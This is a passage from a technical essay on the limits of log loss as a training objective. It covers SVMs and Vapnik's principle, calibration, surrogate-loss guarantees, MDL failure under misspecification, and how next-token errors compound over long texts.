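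InfoNCE therefore fits the claim that NLL is a universal training objective, but the distribution it estimates is over an artificial label. VL-JEPA also uses InfoNCE, so even its advantage over next-token training came from minimising an NLL. The label also contains far less information than an image. Guessing blindly among 256 candidates gives a log loss of 8 bits, so knowledge of the image can lower the loss by at most 8 bits.

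When a network has so little to predict, shortcuts become a problem again. In 2020, Ting Chen and colleagues trained a network to match two crops of the same photograph and found that it could use their similar colours to identify the match. They changed the colours at random to prevent this.

Contrastive models of images and captions can similarly neglect word order. In the Winoground test, a model must match two images with two captions that contain the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Chance is 25%, and people score 89.5%. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, used as a classifier, scored 38.5%, while two contrastive models, OpenCLIP and CLIP, scored 33.0% and 28.2%. Stable Diffusion uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so its advantage over OpenCLIP does not come from a better encoding of the captions. On ImageNet, however,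 OpenCLIP scored 76.8% and Stable Diffusion 61.4%. Neither had been trained on the task, though their training data differed.

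## If only the decision matters, is estimating probabilities wasted effort?

A classifier choosing between two answers only has to find out which is more likely. In the barometer example, rain has a 75% chance when the barometer falls and a 10% chance when it stays steady. A model that gives 51% and 49% instead makes the same choices as one that gives the correct probabilities, and both are wrong on 16% of days, but their log losses are 0.68 and 0.42 nats per day. Training on log loss therefore puts effort into removing a difference that doesn't affect the decisions. LeCun and Huang made a similar complaint about the robot that only has to turn left or right.

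### Vapnik's principle

Vapnik (1999) gives the best-known statement of this complaint in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, where he advises anyone with limited data to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step." He was addressing statisticians who classify by estimating the density of the inputs in each class and comparing them, and he gives two reasons why this wastes data.

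One difficulty is that density estimation is ill-posed, meaning that a tiny change in the data can cause a large change in the estimate. Data give a good estimate of the cumulative distribution function $F(x)$, the probability of a value at or below $x$, but a much less reliable estimate of the density, which is the slope of $F$. Adding the ripple $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to $F$ changes it by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 1.

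The other reason is the number of parameters. If each class follows its own Gaussian distribution in $n$ dimensions, the best boundary between the classes is quadratic and has $n(n+3)/2$ coefficients, or 33,152 for 256 dimensions. Accurately estimating the correlations it depends on can take an unpredictably large number of examples. According to Vapnik, the quadratic rule seldom succeeds in high dimensions, and people use a linear rule with about $n$ parameters even when they know the best boundary is quadratic.

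Neither reason applies directly to a network trained on log loss, because it estimates only the probability of the answer given the input. A later article by Vapnik, *Universal Learning Technology*, extends the objection to these conditional probabilities. Suppose the true rule is a straight line, with one class above it and the other below. A wavy curve that leaves nearly all the data on the correct sides is a poor estimate of the line but predicts almost as well. Vapnik likens seeking the true rule to realism in the philosophy of science, and seeking only good predictions to instrumentalism.

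Vapnik also offers an alternative to the view that all learning is density estimation. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) defines learning as choosing the function with the lowest expected loss, given only a sample of the data. As in Grünwald and Mehta's later framework, density estimation is the special case with log loss, alongside classification with 0-1 loss and regression with squared error. Maximum likelihood is then one example of the general method of minimising average loss on the sample.

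This scheme covers the hinge loss, which entropification could not turn into a probability model with the same solutions. But it provides no way to derive a loss, and that is the main thing a probability model supplies. Log loss is also harder to handle in this scheme than 0-1 loss, because it is unbounded. Vapnik's general bounds on the error for new data hold for any distribution if the loss is bounded, but he notes that no such bound exists for unbounded losses without further information about the functions or the distribution. One reason is that a rare outcome can ruin the sample average, as it did in Haghtalab and colleagues' example.

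### Support vector machines

Minimising the 0-1 loss directly is impractical because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. The support vector machine (SVM), which Vapnik helped to develop, instead minimises the average hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-yf)$, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty favours a boundary with a wide margin between the classes.

If we label the measurements 1 and 2 from the clustering example as $-1$, and 4 and 5 as $+1$, the SVM with a small penalty learns the score $f(x) = x - 3$. The boundary is at 3, and the nearest examples, 2 and 4, have scores of $-1$ and $+1$. The hinge loss is zero for all four examples. The boundary would stay at 3 if we deleted the examples at 1 and 5, or if we moved the example at 5 to 50.

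Log loss, by contrast, keeps falling on the same data as $c$ grows in the score $c(x-3)$, although every choice of $c$ puts the boundary at 3. The total log loss is 0.88 nats when $c$ is 1 and 0.00009 nats when $c$ is 10. Training on log loss therefore keeps changing the probabilities long after the decisions are settled.

The hinge loss ignores probabilities even when the labels are noisy. If an input has the answer $+1$ with probability $p$, the expected hinge loss for a score between $-1$ and 1 is

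$$p(1-f)+(1-p)(1+f)=1-(2p-1)f$$

The expected hinge loss of an SVM is lowest at a score of $f=1$ whenever the probability $p$ of the positive class is above one half, and at $f=-1$ whenever it is below. An ideal SVM therefore gives the same score to an input with a 51% chance of being positive and one with a 99% chance.

A method that estimates no probabilities can still use a very large number of parameters. Vapnik's book reports fitting polynomials of up to degree 7 to inputs with 256 dimensions, and one of degree 7 has about $1.6\times10^{13}$ coefficients. These never have to be listed, because the computation needs only a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. In Vapnik's theory, a wide margin limits overfitting by bounding the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of rules can divide in every possible way. If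 all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin and the margin is 0.1, the VC dimension is at most 101, however many coefficients there are.

As evidence, Vapnik cites a 2001 competition to predict which molecules would be biologically active, with 1,909 training examples and 139,351 features. The winner among 119 competitors scored 68.1%, while an SVM scored 74.5%. A version of the SVM that predicted labels only for the given test molecules, without first learning a general rule, scored 82.3%. These results fit the principle, but the last method also used the test inputs during learning, and this extra information may explain its gain, just as unlabelled measurements can help a generative model. The SVM differed from the winner in its whole method as well as its loss, so the loss may not explain the gap between them.

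### Sparse solutions or recoverable probabilities

An SVM with a kernel computes its score for a new input by comparing it with stored training examples:

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the kernel and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of example $x_i$. Examples with a non-zero weight are the support vectors, such as examples 2 and 4 above. A solution with few support vectors is sparse, and it is faster to use because we can discard the other examples.

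Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, prove that this sparseness is incompatible with estimating probabilities. They consider convex losses of the form $\phi(yf)$ as the data grow without limit. If such a loss lets one recover a probability such as 30% from the score, then every example whose probability lies between 30% and 70% becomes a support vector. Giving up on estimating part of that range would not reduce the number of support vectors. The only way to regain sparseness is to give up estimating probabilities near 0% and 100%.

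For some losses they calculate the exact percentage of examples that become support vectors, among inputs with a given chance of the less likely answer. The table compares this percentage for the hinge loss $h$, its square $h^2$, and the mixture $\tfrac13h^2+\tfrac23h$.

| Chance of the less likely answer | Hinge | Mixture | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 100 |
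| 25% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The squared hinge loss recovers every probability and keeps every noisy example. The mixture recovers probabilities between 25% and 75%. In that range its ideal score is $4p-2$, so a score of 0.4 means 60%, but a score of 1 could mean any probability from 75% up. Log loss recovers all probabilities and never becomes flat, so it gives no sparseness.

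The theorem shows that a classifier that estimates probabilities needs more storage and runs more slowly, but it doesn't show that the classifier is less accurate. It also concerns classifiers that keep their training examples. A neural network discards them after training, so it gains nothing from this sparseness.

### When the costs change

The strongest practical reason to estimate probabilities is that the relative harm of different mistakes can change after training. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability $p$. If an unnecessary treatment and a missed case are equally bad, treatment is better when $p$ is above 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as bad, treatment is better when $9p$ exceeds $1-p$, which means $p$ is above 0.1.

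Suppose a calibrated model gives 700 patients a 2% chance of disease, 200 a 20% chance and 100 a 70% chance. Of these 1,000 patients, 124 have the disease.

| | Treat above 50% | Treat above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 100 | 300 |
| Unnecessary treatments | 30 | 190 |
| Missed cases | 54 | 14 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 84 | 204 |
| Total cost if a missed case costs 9 | 516 | 316 |

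With probabilities, the doctor changes one number and reduces the cost from 516 to 316. An ideal SVM trained to treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad would give a score of $-1$ to all 900 patients whose chance is below 50%. Moving its threshold could not separate patients with a 20% chance from those with a 2% chance, so someone would have to retrain it with different weights on the two mistakes. The same problem arises if the hospital wants to send uncertain cases to a specialist, or if patients weigh the risks differently.

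This reply does not apply where the costs are known and fixed. It also depends on the probabilities being accurate near the new threshold. If the model had given the middle group 5% instead of 20%, lowering the threshold to 10% would not have changed any decisions.

### Fast learning from estimated probabilities

Vapnik's argument was about the amount of data, and for some years theoretical results seemed to support it. A plug-in classifier estimates the probability $p(x)$ of the answer "yes" for each input and says "yes" if the estimate is above one half. Its excess error is at most twice the average error in the estimated probabilities. Bounds based on this shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. For classifiers that minimise the number of training errors, the excess error can shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt n$, or faster when few inputs have $p(x)$ near one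 half.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) showed that the comparison was unfair. The slow rates were proved assuming that $p(x)$ is a smooth function, and the fast ones assuming that the boundary between the classes is simple. Neither assumption implies the other. When Audibert and Tsybakov added the condition on close calls to the plug-in theory, they found that plug-in classifiers also learn fast.

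Their reasoning starts from the fact that an error in a probability matters only if it moves the estimate across one half. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chance of "yes" equals the input. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, only inputs between 0.48 and 0.52 can get the wrong decision. These are 4% of the inputs, and a wrong decision on one of them raises its chance of error by at most 4 percentage points, so the overall error rate is at most 0.16 points above the lowest possible. The older bound, twice the average error in the probabilities, allows 4 points.

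In this example, the new argument squares the rate at which the excess error shrinks. For one input variable and a probability function with a standard degree of smoothness, and ignoring constants, the older rate is $n^{-2/5}$, which is 0.025 for 10,000 examples, and the new rate is $n^{-4/5}$, or 0.0006. When close calls are rarer still, the excess error can shrink faster than $1/n$, which many had thought impossible. Audibert and Tsybakov conclude that the assumption about complexity matters more than whether a method estimates probabilities or minimises errors, and they construct a hybrid of the two that achieves the best possible rate.

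The result shows that estimating probabilities need not be slower. It is less informative about photographs or text, because the rates get much worse as the number of input variables grows. With 100 variables and the same smoothness, $n^{-4/5}$ becomes about $n^{-1/26}$. The estimator in the main proofs fits the labels by squared error on nearby examples, so the theorem supports estimating probabilities but not log loss in particular.

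### From excess log loss to excess error

Minimising log loss minimises the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's, and a model that gives the true probabilities achieves the lowest possible error rate by choosing the more probable answer. Other losses lead to the same decisions. Bartlett and Tewari cite the general condition for a convex loss $\phi(yf)$ to do this: its slope at a score of zero must exist and be negative. The slope is $-1$ for hinge loss, $-\tfrac12$ for log loss and $-2$ for squared error, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, minimising any of the three also minimises the error rate.

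A real model only gets close to the lowest log loss. To see what that guarantees, fix an input where the true probability of "yes" is $p$ and the model's is $q$. If the model chooses the less likely answer, the error rate there is higher than necessary by $|2p-1|$. But a wrong choice means that $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so $p$ is closer to one half than to $q$, and

$$\text{excess error}=2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|\le 2|p-q|$$

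The next step bounds $|p-q|$ by the KL divergence. As a function of $q$, the divergence is zero at $q=p$ and has the slope $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. Since $q(1-q)$ is never more than one quarter, the slope is at least $4|q-p|$ in size. Adding up the slope from $p$ to $q$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\ge 2(p-q)^2$$

which is a case of Pinsker's inequality. Combining the two results gives an excess error of at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for this input. The average of a square root is never greater than the square root of the average, so over all inputs

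$$\text{excess error}\le\sqrt{2\times\text{excess log loss in nats}}$$

An excess log loss of 0.02 nats therefore allows an excess error of up to 20 percentage points. If the lowest possible error rate is 5%, the model could be wrong up to 25% of the time. To guarantee an excess error of at most one percentage point, the excess log loss would have to be at most 0.00005 nats.

The worst case can occur, but it is unusual. Suppose every input has a 60% chance of "yes" and the model predicts slightly less than 50%. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats, and the model is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. If every input instead has a 90% chance of "yes" and the model predicts 83%, the divergence is again 0.02 nats, but every decision is right. The guarantee is better for clear-cut problems. If the likelier answer always has at least a 90% chance, a wrong decision raises the probability of error on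 that input by at least 0.8. The inequality for a single input then limits the excess error to 2.5 times the excess log loss, so 0.02 nats allows an excess error of at most 0.05.

For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss, with no square root. When every chance is 60%, a score just below zero has an excess hinge loss of 0.2, the same as its excess error. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes a long-standing conflict between ease of training and the strength of the guarantee. Smooth losses such as log loss are easier to minimise, but their guarantees involve a square root. The hinge loss has a linear guarantee, but its sharp corner slows training.

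The square root does not mean that log loss needs more data. In a well-specified family with $k$ parameters, the excess log loss of maximum likelihood typically shrinks like $k/(2n)$, so its square root shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This is also the general rate for classifiers that minimise training errors.

Mohri and Zhong get a linear guarantee for decisions without giving up probabilities. Their loss is a straight line for scores between $-1$ and 1, with smooth curves attached on either side. The excess error is then at most the excess loss, as with hinge loss. When the curve is log loss, the loss for a score outside the straight part is twice the log loss of that score moved one unit towards zero, plus 2 if the decision is wrong. The loss therefore combines log loss with 0-1 loss, and the probability can still be recovered from the ideal score. For an input with a 70% chance, the ideal score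 is 1.85, and subtracting 1 gives 0.85, the logarithm of the odds.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, where the chance of corruption depended on the image, training with the new loss gave 2.6% higher accuracy than training with cross-entropy. For sequence labelling with many possible labels, training with the new loss was also 17.4 times faster than training a conditional random field by maximum likelihood, because it did not need the exact sum over neighbouring labels.

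### Guarantees for restricted families

The square-root bound measures excess log loss from the lowest value that any function could reach, but a real model family may contain no function close to that value. If the best function in the family has an excess log loss of 0.08 nats, the bound allows an excess error of 0.4 even after perfect training. More data cannot lower that limit, and the function in the family with the lowest log loss may not have the lowest error.

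Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops bounds that compare a model with the best in its own family, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Much of this work was joint with Anqi Mao and Mehryar Mohri. The bounds have the form

$$\text{error}-\text{best error}+M_{0\text{-}1}\;\le\;\Gamma\big(\text{log loss}-\text{best log loss}+M_{\log}\big)$$

where "best" means the lowest value within the family, and $\Gamma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The minimizability gap $M$ is the family's lowest expected loss minus the loss it could reach if it were free to use a different member for each input.

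The gap can be much smaller than the family's distance from the truth. Suppose it rains with a 99% chance every day, and the family contains only constant forecasts between 10% and 90%. The best of these is 90%, with an excess log loss of 0.071 nats, so the older bound allows an excess error of up to 0.38. But 90% is the best forecast in the family for every input, so the gap is zero, and the new bound guarantees that this forecast leads to the best decisions the family allows.

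The gain disappears if the family can give any score to any one input but cannot set scores for different inputs separately. For example, in the town with the barometer, a constant forecast can have any value but must ignore the reading. The best constant for log loss, 36%, has a loss of 0.653 nats, while a separate constant for each reading would give 0.420, so $M_{\log}$ is 0.233. The corresponding error rates are 36% and 16%, so $M_{0\text{-}1}$ is 0.20. For a family of this kind $\Gamma(t)$ is again $\sqrt{2t}$, and the bound allows the 36% forecast to have an error rate up to 48 percentage points above that of the constant with the fewest errors. The two error rates are actually equal, because both constants always predict dry weather.

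The new theory therefore helps most when a family's only limitation is a cap on its scores. Zhong also proves that the square root is unavoidable near zero for a broad class of smooth losses, so the size of the gap remains a reason to choose one of these losses over another. This result does not apply to the linear-core losses, because they are linear around a score of zero.

### Squared error instead of cross-entropy

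Bounds like these are too loose to determine which loss will work better for a particular network, so the losses have to be compared by experiment. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, training each network five times from different starting points. Squared error matched or beat cross-entropy on 22 of them. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

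| Task | Network | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | BERT | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| The same task | LSTM with convolutions | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Characters of text (text8) | Transformer-XL | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| Text of Wikipedia (enwik8) | Transformer-XL | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
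| ImageNet photographs | EfficientNet | 74.6 | 77.0 |

On one set of recorded audiobooks, squared error got 9.8% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for cross-entropy. Many of the other differences were a few tenths of a point, and several of the 22 results were ties. Squared error lost most clearly on EfficientNet. The comparison probably favoured cross-entropy, because Hui and Belkin kept the settings earlier researchers had chosen for it, changing only the learning rate and, for tasks with many labels, the scaling of the loss.

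Hui and Belkin also removed the softmax, which they found hindered training with squared error. Without a softmax, the slope for the correct label does not shrink with its probability. This may explain why squared error looks better in their results than in those of Shao and colleagues, who kept the softmax when training translation models on the Brier loss. But Hui and Belkin's tasks had at most 1,000 labels, and their networks are small and old by the standards of 2026, so their results do not show that squared error would work as well for a large language model.

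The results are evidence against the logarithm and the softmax, but not against estimating probabilities. The expected squared error for each label is lowest when the output equals the label's true probability, even though nothing forces the outputs to be positive or to sum to one. Squared error is also the NLL of a Gaussian noise model, as derived earlier. That model is wrong for one-hot labels, which contain only zeros and ones, yet it often leads to decisions as good as those of the correct categorical model.

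For tasks with 1,000 labels, Hui and Belkin set the target for the correct label to 30 instead of 1 and gave its error 15 times the weight of the other labels' errors. The ideal output is then 18.75 for a label with a 10% chance of being correct and 28.1 for one with a 50% chance. The labels stay in the same order, so the decisions don't change, but anyone who wants probabilities has to undo the scaling.

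Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, argue that squared error is in fact the better way to get probabilities. With two answers coded as $-1$ and $+1$, the ideal scores are:

| True chance of $+1$ | Hinge loss | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 1 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 1 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
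| 99.9% | 1 | 6.91 | 0.998 |

The ideal score under log loss grows without limit as the probability $p$ approaches 1, whereas under squared error it is $2p-1$. Hu and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on squared error with a penalty on the weights, converge to the true probabilities for every input. In their image experiments, squared error gave similar accuracy to cross-entropy and better calibration. The proof relies on a simplified theory of training in which the network stays close to its starting point, so it does not establish this result for the deep networks that engineers use.

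### Better accuracy with a worse NLL

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers trained on cross-entropy were often badly calibrated, with predicted probabilities well above their accuracy. They tracked one deep network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, its NLL on test images rose while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%.

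Accuracy and NLL can rise together because NLL depends heavily on how confident the mistakes are. Suppose a network classifies 71 of 100 images correctly, assigning the right label a probability of 90% on each, and assigns the right label 20% on the other 29. Its average log loss is 0.54 nats. After more training, it classifies 73 correctly, with 99% on the right label each time, but assigns the right label only 1% on the other 27. Its average log loss rises to 1.25 nats.

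As the SVM example shows, the overconfidence arises because scaling up all of a network's scores still lowers the training loss once the network classifies every training example correctly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes this situation as common, since engineers often build networks large enough to fit their training data exactly, and these networks still predict well on new data. Their success weakens Vapnik's argument that solving an unnecessarily general problem takes too many examples, because they often have far more parameters than training examples.

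Anyone who cares only about decisions should therefore use the error rate on new data instead of the NLL to choose when to stop training. Confident mistakes are also less of a problem when a model sees most of its training data only once, because it cannot keep raising its confidence on examples it has already learned.

Guo and colleagues also found a repair that takes little computation, called temperature scaling. It divides all of a trained network's scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the NLL on examples not used for training. With a temperature of 2, the weather scores of 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the probability of sun falls from 84% to 63%. Scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so sun is still the most probable outcome and the error rate does not change. But it can change which patients the doctor with a 10% threshold treats. If an overconfident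 model gave a patient a 6% chance of disease, scaling by the same temperature would raise it to 20%, and the doctor would now treat the patient.

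## What happens when no model in the family is correct?

Suppose a family contains only two models for answering yes-or-no questions. The first is wrong 10% of the time but gives every answer it chooses a probability of 99.9%. The second is wrong 20% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 80%. Their expected log losses are 0.69 and 0.50 nats, so training on log loss favors the second model even though it makes twice as many mistakes, and more data would only make that selection more certain.

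Almost all of the overconfident model's loss comes from its mistakes, which cost 6.9 nats each. Lowering its stated probability to 90% changes none of its answers but cuts the loss to 0.33 nats, and training then selects it. An obvious repair is therefore to let every classifier learn its own error rate. A classifier that is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, and states that rate correctly, has an expected log loss of

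$$H(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. This rises with $e$ up to one half, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest log loss.

### A lucky classifier in an infinite list

Grünwald and Langford (2007) prove in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* that the repair can fail when the family is infinite, even with unlimited data. They use the entropified 0-1 loss from earlier to turn each classifier $c$ into a set of distributions, one for each possible error rate. They asked three Bayesian statisticians how they would handle the problem, and all three proposed the same conversion.

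An infinite list of classifiers usually includes some that fit any given sample by accident, so the learner also needs a prior $P(c)$ that favours classifiers near the top of the list. The minimum description length (MDL) principle then chooses the classifier that gives the shortest description of the labels. For $m$ examples, of which the classifier gets a share $\hat e$ wrong, the length in bits is about

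$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(c)}+m\,H(\hat e)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the classifier, and the second is the number needed to list its mistakes. Choosing the classifier with the highest posterior probability gives nearly the same result.

This method fails on a problem with one good classifier, which is wrong 20% of the time, and infinitely many bad ones below it on the list, each wrong 35% of the time. On the 70% of examples that are hard, the bad classifiers' answers are independent coin flips. On the other 30%, they are all correct.

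About 7,000 of the 10,000 examples are hard. A given bad classifier gets all of these right with probability $2^{-7000}$, so one of roughly the first $2^{7000}$ bad classifiers will probably make no errors. Specifying a classifier that far down the list takes about 7,000 bits.

| | Good classifier | Lucky classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the 10,000 training examples | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong on new examples | 20% | 35% |
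| Bits to name it | a few | about 7,000 |
| Bits to list its mistakes | about 7,220 | 0 |

MDL chooses the lucky classifier. Doubling the data doubles both totals, so MDL again chooses a lucky classifier, though a different one from further down the list. It does so whenever the naming cost is below $H(0.2)=0.722$ bits per example. The naming cost per example is twice the bad classifiers' error rate, so MDL can choose a classifier with an error rate of nearly 0.36 when the best classifier's is 0.2.

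The conversion goes wrong because it assumes that a classifier is equally likely to misclassify each example. These data mix hard examples with easy ones, so no distribution in the family is the true one. If one were, a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob would apply, and the posterior would converge to that distribution.

Description length also puts a high value on a perfect record, because $H$ is very steep near zero. A learner that penalises the error rate directly does not have this problem. Grünwald and Langford's example of such a learner minimises

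$$\hat e+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(c))+\ln m}{2m}}$$

On the 10,000 examples, this is about 0.49 for the lucky classifier and about 0.22 for the good one, if the good one's prior probability is 10%. With enough data, this learner's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest in the family, whatever the true distribution.

Full Bayesian prediction averages over all the classifiers instead of choosing one. Grünwald and Langford prove a smaller increase in error for this method, from 0.2 for the best classifier to about 0.259, though they suspect the true figure is also 0.36. The earlier guarantee for mixtures still holds, so the average log loss cannot end up above 0.722 bits per example. Each wrong decision adds at least one bit of log loss, so the guarantee implies only that at most 72% of decisions are wrong in the long run.

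Grünwald and Langford agree that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice. It requires a family of infinite VC dimension and a prior that falls slowly along the list of classifiers. If the prior is instead inversely proportional to the square of a classifier's position, naming a classifier takes twice as many bits. This construction then doesn't raise the error when the best classifier's error is 20%, but it can still raise a best error of 5% to about 7%.

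### A heavier penalty for complexity

The failure suggests that MDL penalizes complicated classifiers too lightly. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) multiply the number of bits needed to name the classifier by a weight $\lambda$ and derive the worst-case error for every value of $\lambda$.

With the ordinary weight of 1, the worst case is slightly worse than Grünwald and Langford's. In Zhu and Srebro's construction, the bad classifiers make independent mistakes on every example instead of only on hard ones. If each is wrong with probability $e'$, a perfect record on $m$ examples has a probability of $(1-e')^m$, and naming a classifier that achieves it takes about $-m\log_2(1-e')$ bits. For an error of 35% this is 0.62 bits per example instead of 0.70. The lucky classifier wins whenever

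$$-\log_2(1-e')<H(0.2)$$

which means that $e'$ can be anything below $1-2^{-H(0.2)}$, or about 0.39. Zhu and Srebro also prove that no prior and no source of data can do more damage than this in the limit. Their formulas give these worst cases when the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time:

| Weight on the naming cost | Worst error with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 27% |
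| 10 | 21% |

No fixed weight brings the worst case down to 20%, but a weight that grows with the amount of data $m$ does if it grows more slowly than $m/\log m$. A good choice is $\sqrt m$. If the weight exceeds about ten times $m$, the prior can outweigh the data completely, and the error can approach 50%.

### Log loss in misspecified regression

Failure can occur even without an infinite family. Li, Han and Jun (2026), in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression*, construct an example with only two models, both of which stay well away from probabilities of 0 and 1. The task is to predict a number between zero and one, and predictions are judged by their average distance from the expected answer. The log loss for an answer $y$ and a prediction $q$ is $-y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q)$, whose expected value is lowest when $q$ is the expected answer.

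Suppose the answer is always 0.5, and 1% of inputs are a rare type. The "spike" model predicts 0.5 for ordinary inputs and 0.75 for rare ones. The "flat" model predicts 0.525 for every input.

| | Spike | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the right answer | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| Excess log loss (nats) | 0.00144 | 0.00125 |

Log loss selects the flat model, whose average error is ten times larger. Near the right answer, excess log loss grows with the square of the error, so a small error on every input adds less loss than a large error on a few. In general, if rare inputs make up a share $p$ of the total, the average error is $\sqrt p/4$ for the flat model and $p/4$ for the other. The ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. Squared error has the same weakness.

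If predictions may come close to zero, training can select a much worse model. Suppose the spike model predicts $e^{-100}$ for the rare 1% of inputs and the flat model predicts 0.75 everywhere. Their average errors are 0.005 and 0.25, but their excess log losses are 0.49 and 0.14 nats, so training again selects the flat model. If the rare inputs become rarer and the spike model's predictions for them shrink enough to keep its log loss higher, its error approaches zero, but training still selects the flat model, whose error stays at 0.25.

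Li and colleagues analyse a different way of choosing, which Yannick Baraud and Guillaume Maillard introduced in 2025. It tests each model $f$ against every challenger $h$ in the family by averaging

$$(y-f(x))\,\mathrm{sign}(h(x)-f(x))$$

over the data. The average is large if the answers tend to lie on the challenger's side of $f$. The method chooses the model whose strongest challenger has the lowest average. In the example with predictions of 0.75 and 0.525, the flat model scores 0.0025 as a challenger to the spike model, and the spike model scores 0.0245 as a challenger to the flat one, so the method chooses the spike model.

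With enough data, the error of the chosen model is at most about three times the lowest in the family. Li and colleagues prove that no method that must choose a member of the family can guarantee a factor below three. The method has to compare every pair of models, and no sum of separate losses for each model can replace that comparison. Choosing by log loss is also not a mistake by its own standard, since someone compressing the answers would want the flat model.

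### How errors compound in text

The bad tokens that truncated sampling guards against also matter when training selects between models. Suppose each prompt has exactly one correct continuation of 500 tokens. A "patchy" model is perfect except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of 50%. An "imprecise" model gives each correct token a probability of 99.95% on every prompt.

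| | Patchy | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss per token (nats) | 0.00069 | 0.00050 |
| Texts of 500 tokens with a mistake | 0.1% | 22% |
| Texts of 5,000 tokens with a mistake | 0.1% | 92% |

Next-token training selects the imprecise model. It is closer to the truth than the patchy model for a single token, but its small errors add up over a text. The patchy model's errors are concentrated in a few texts, where further errors add little because the text is already wrong.

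Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this effect with the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole texts,

$$D^2(p,q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2$$

which is 0 when two distributions agree and 2 when they have no outcome in common. In the example it averages 0.002 for the patchy model and 0.235 for the imprecise one. Rohatgi and colleagues ask by what factor the distance of the trained model can exceed the smallest distance in the family. Here the factor is about 117.

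The problem does not arise when the family contains the correct model. With $n$ training texts, maximum likelihood over $N$ models then gives a squared distance of at most $2\ln(N/\delta)/n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million models, a million texts and a 1% chance of failure, this bound is about 0.00004, whether the texts have 500 tokens or 5,000. Predicting one token at a time therefore does not inevitably make errors compound.

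When the family is misspecified, the factor for log loss can grow in proportion to the length $T$ of the text. It also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between a true token probability and the model's. If that ratio is unbounded, so is the factor, and training can fail completely even though the family contains a good model.

The training texts do contain enough information to avoid this. A method called the ρ-estimator compares the probabilities that pairs of models give to whole texts, and replaces the logarithm of their ratio $r$ with

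$$\frac{\sqrt{1/r}-1}{\sqrt{1/r}+1}$$

This lies between −1 and 1, so no single text can dominate the comparison. In the example, the method chooses the patchy model. Its factor is a constant that does not depend on the length of the text. However, the method has to search for the best model and its strongest rival at once, which is impractical for large families.

Rohatgi and colleagues also find two improvements to next-token training that require less computation. One trains several models on separate parts of the data and uses the ρ-estimator only to choose among them, which protects against an unlucky sample. The other applies when a small model learns to imitate a larger one whose probabilities are available. It mixes a tiny share of the larger model's probability into the small model's during training, which removes the dependence on extreme ratios. With these changes, the factor is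 roughly $T$.

When no model in the family is correct, training may return a model whose squared distance from the true distribution is larger than the best model's. For any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each token, the worst-case ratio of these squared distances grows at least as fast as $T$, the number of tokens. The proof uses a family with separate parameters for each position in the text, and its best model has a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$. For 100 tokens, 100 times that distance is still negligible, so the theorem limits what these methods can guarantee but does not show that much harm occurs.

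Other kinds of training are limited by computation. Rohatgi and colleagues study next-token models that apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for these models can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of the length $T$. This doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt T$. For texts with only two kinds of token, they give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time and reduces the factor to about $T/K$, but its running time rises steeply with $K$.

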